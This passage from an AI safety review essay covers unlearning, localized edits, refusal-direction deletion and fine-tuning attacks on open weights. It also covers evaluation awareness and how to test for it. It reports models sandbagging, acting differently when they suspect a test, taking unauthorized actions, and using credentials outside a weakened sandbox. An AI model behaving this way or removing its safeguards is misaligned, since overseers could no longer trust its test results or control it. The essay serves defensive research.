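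| Data filtering (O'Brien and colleagues) | Before training | Resisted 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens | Under 1% more compute, and up to 8–9% of documents | Missed documents; information in the prompt |
| Gradient routing (Cloud and colleagues) | Before training | Better than filtering when labels are incomplete | Worse performance the more data it routes | Large initial damage in the 700-million-parameter model |
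| Selective gradient masking (Shilov and colleagues) | Before training | 350 steps, the same as strict filtering | 5–6% more compute | Evidence from small models; probably information in the prompt |

The methods with the strongest evidence of lasting removal for little extra compute require the developer to choose the subject to remove before training starts. That is realistic for biological weapons, which are a known danger. It doesn't work when a person asks a company to remove her address from an existing model, or when a model turns out to have a dangerous ability that nobody expected. In those cases the developer has to change the finished model, using either a block that an attacker with the weights may undo or a repair that takes a large part of the compute of a new training run.

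Data filtering is also hard to reverse. A developer who filters out biology and later wants a model for medical researchers has to add the missing knowledge by further training, and Shilov and colleagues cite evidence that this may work less well than learning it in pretraining. Gradient masking avoids the problem because a single training run produces two versions of the model. The developer can give trusted researchers the one with the reserved weights intact and release the other, without those weights, to everyone else.

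## What localized edits can support in safety work

A developer who cannot afford to rebuild a finished model has to decide whether blocking the unwanted knowledge is good enough. That depends on what other people can do to the model, and on whether the developer wants to claim that the model cannot produce certain outputs or only that it does not.

### Three levels of access

| What a person can do | Is blocked knowledge protection enough? | Evidence that would show it |
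|---|---|---|
| Send queries | Yes, if the block withstands every prompt | Skilled testers fail with varied wordings, languages and indirect questions |
| Fine-tune through a service | Only together with the provider's own checks | The same testers fail after retraining on data the service would accept, for as long as it allows |
| Hold the weights | No | Relearning is as slow as in a model that never had the knowledge, up to a stated amount of compute |

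The evidence in the first row is always incomplete because, as Deeb and Roger point out, nobody can try every prompt. They propose retraining as a test even when the threat is clever prompting. Retraining on some forgotten facts changes a model more than a prompt does, so if it fails to bring back the other facts, prompts will probably fail too. If the other facts do come back, prompts alone may still be unable to recover them.

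Companies that give outsiders only query access also put safeguards outside the network. Anthropic offers one model under two names, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organizations in biomedical research and cybersecurity to apply for access to Mythos. Fable is available to everyone, but classifiers check its requests. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the classifiers block high-risk cybersecurity tasks and most biology research, and an older Claude model answers instead. The weights contain everything the classifiers withhold, so this protection works only while Anthropic keeps the weights to itself. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 therefore lists security against theft of the weights alongside classifiers,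 access controls and a bug bounty.

A fine-tuning service lets customers change a model without giving them its weights. Since training on harmless text can undo some blocks, the provider has to test each customized model as well as the original. It can also reject some training data, limit the number of training steps and run its classifiers on the customized model's output.

None of this helps once the weights are public. When OpenAI released two open-weight models in August 2025, its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warned that attackers could fine-tune them to bypass refusals, and that OpenAI could then neither add safeguards nor withdraw access. OpenAI therefore fine-tuned the larger model to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and concluded that it still fell short of "High", the level at which OpenAI requires strong safeguards. This is evidence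 about what the model can do after a determined attempt to make it dangerous, but better data or training methods than OpenAI used could change the result.

### "Cannot" and "will not"

OpenAI argues from inability, claiming that a model can't do something harmful even if someone tries hard to make it. Developers can also argue from disposition, claiming that the model could do it but won't. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 uses both kinds of argument. Anthropic treats the model as able to help people with basic technical training make known biological or chemical weapons, so safety there depends on safeguards. For novel weapons, Anthropic argues that the model can't replace scarce experts because of weaknesses in its work.

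The two arguments need different tests. To show inability, a developer has to get the best possible performance out of the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 describes biology tests on versions from several stages of training, including a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, and reports the highest score. To show disposition, a developer has to observe the finished model in situations like those it will face in use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) similarly separates the claim that its models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly from the claim that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely.

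A localized edit normally supports only the second kind of argument. The developer can show that the model no longer answers the questions that were tested. An inability claim must also cover untested questions and any retraining within the stated budget. Most edits and unlearning methods fail to support that claim, since retraining on a few hundred facts restored most of the other facts. An edit to refusal leaves the knowledge in the model and changes only what the model does with it.

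An edit could in principle support an inability argument if the edited model relearned the material as slowly as a model that had never seen it. Little of the forgotten knowledge returned after Guo's edits to lookup layers. This is the most promising case so far, but it involved only athletes and three sports.

Low scores can also mislead when a model has not been edited, because it may deliberately underperform on a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. In *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Kumari reports Anthropic's concern that a model could do this to improve its chances of release or to reduce monitoring. Anthropic had a grader model check for sandbagging in 800 transcripts from tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, the predecessor of Mythos 5.2. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, no transcript scored above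 1 out of 10 for sandbagging. This is weak evidence against underperformance that leaves no trace in the text. Sandbagging and unlearning that only blocks knowledge both lower the score while leaving the ability intact, and retraining can help expose both.

### Suppressing the signs of a test

Arguments that a model is safe because of its disposition assume that it behaves in use as it does in tests. A model that can recognize tests may behave differently during them, so developers use localized edits to check for this. They look for internal representations of being tested, suppress them, and measure whether the model's behaviour changes.

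Researchers first find the model's representation of being tested, using features from a sparse autoencoder or the average difference between activations on paired prompts, much as they do for refusal. They then subtract that direction from the residual stream, rerun the same tests, and compare the results. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes how Anthropic applied this to Claude Sonnet 4.5. One pair of prompts presented a scenario as either fictional or real. Steering along these directions made the model less likely to mention that it might be in a test, and sometimes raised the rate of misaligned responses.

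Anthropic repeated the test on later models. *Claude Opus 4.6*, a review by the blogger thezvi, quotes Anthropic's finding that suppression modestly increased cooperation with misuse and harmful system prompts and had limited effects elsewhere. For Claude Mythos Preview, *Evaluation Awareness* summarizes results for six steering conditions, of which the one aimed at sensitivity to monitoring gave the highest misalignment score. That score was about 2.6, and Anthropic's audits typically use a scale that goes up to 10. It was still lower than the scores of Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 without steering.

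Anthropic mentions two ways to interpret the rise in misuse. The model may be more willing to help with misuse in real use than tests suggest. Or checking whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognizes misuse, and the same process would then protect it in real use too. thezvi thinks the second idea should be easy to test. One way would be to see whether the representation is also active on real attempts at misuse, and whether suppressing it there changes the reply.

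### What a small effect means

Suppose that several representations together carry the information that the model is in a test. Let $s$ be their combined strength, $s_1$ the part that steering removes, and $B$ the rate of bad behaviour at a given strength. The test measures the first of these quantities, but the developer needs the second:

$$\text{measured} = B(s - s_1) - B(s) \qquad\qquad \text{needed} = B(0) - B(s)$$

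Suppose five representations of the same information each contribute one unit to a total. The model misbehaves in 2 percent of cases if the total is at least 2, and in 20 percent if it is lower. Removing one representation leaves a total of 4, so the measured effect is zero, although removing all five would raise misbehaviour by 18 percentage points. A small effect therefore shows that the model does not depend on that one representation alone. It is reassuring about the information as a whole only if little of it remains after the edit.

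According to thezvi, steering Opus 4.6 reduced how often it mentioned being tested but had little impact on its unspoken awareness of being tested, much of which apparently remained. A linear probe at the edited layer can't detect what is left, because the deletion itself makes the probe fail, so researchers would have to look in later layers or for nonlinear traces.

A small average can also hide large effects in opposite directions. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic converted internal activations from transcripts flagged by its monitoring into short descriptions. In some transcripts, the descriptions presented the situation as a test, which the model never mentioned, and the model behaved well. In others, the descriptions also presented it as a test, but the model took an unauthorized action. If suppressing the model's representation of being tested made 10 replies in 100 worse and 8 better, the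 average would barely change even though 18 replies depended on that representation. Developers should therefore report how many transcripts changed as well as the average score.

Large effects need a control too, because any change to the activations can degrade a model. Subtracting a random vector of the same size shows how much of the effect comes from disturbing the activations at all. A second control would be a model known to behave differently when it is being tested, like those Hua was training. If suppression fails to change that model's behaviour, a null result in other models means little.

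### The newest figures

Anthropic's newest published figures are for Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. An investigator with interpretability tools examines each audit transcript, and a judge model scores how far internal signs of being tested shaped a concrete choice. A score of 6 or more out of 10 means that the evidence connects the two. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, gives the share of transcripts that reached this level:

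| Model | Share of transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

cheema's complaint is that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how this awareness changes behaviour, in either direction or size. The objection is sound. A score of 6 means that awareness influenced a choice, but not whether the choice became better or worse. This matters for reading Anthropic's other results. In more than 1,800 scenarios with a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated environment for running a model's code), Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials outside it in 3.1 percent of cases, compared with 21 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 39 percent for Mythos 5. Better training could explain the fall, and so could better recognition of tests. Anthropic itself says that the model's frequent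 suspicion of being tested makes real-world behaviour harder to predict.

An outside experiment suggests that the second explanation deserves attention. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, put models in an environment with a tempting shortcut and sometimes added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line lowered Fable 5.2's rate of taking the shortcut from 34 to 7 percent, but Fable 5.1's only from 57 to 53 percent. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the figures come from one environment and the one added line that seemed most likely to matter. Still, a modest effect in Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.6 is weak evidence about models that respond this strongly to a single sentence.

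### Spread-out knowledge and narrow safeguards

To remove dangerous knowledge, developers have to find or rebuild most of what supports it, whereas a small change can weaken refusal on every topic at once. This imbalance is bad for safety, especially when people can change the model's weights. It is less extreme than the simplest account suggests, because some refusals survive the removal of the main refusal direction.

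One advantage of a narrow signal is that a provider can monitor it. A provider who controls the model can also monitor the separate harmfulness direction that Zhao's group found and stop the reply if it indicates a harmful request, although this check missed many harmful requests in two of the group's three models.

Developers can also try to make refusal training affect more than the first few tokens of a reply. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that safety training changes a model's predictions mainly for those tokens. If they don't start a refusal, the model is unlikely to refuse later in the reply. The researchers added training examples in which a reply begins harmfully and then turns into a refusal. In tests where Llama 2 7B's reply was started with harmful text, the share of harmful replies fell from 42–57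 percent to under 5 percent. The gain against adversarial suffixes was smaller, with harmful replies about halved on one benchmark.

Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) tested another way to spread out refusals in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, where "abliteration" means deleting the refusal direction. They fine-tuned three chat models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters to explain at length why a request is a problem before refusing it, so that the refusal covers many tokens. Deleting the refusal direction then lowered the refusal rate by at most 10 percent, whereas it lowered the rate by 70 to 80 percent in the original models.

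Longer refusals may have spread the signal over several independent directions, or only moved it away from where the standard method is applied. Counting the independent directions before and after training, with the strict test that Wollschläger's group used, would help distinguish these cases. If the signal only moved, the protection would last only until someone looked elsewhere, much as RepNoise seemed to work until Deeb and Roger searched more learning rates. Both defences also leave the harmful knowledge in place, so they strengthen claims about what a model will do, but not about what it can do.
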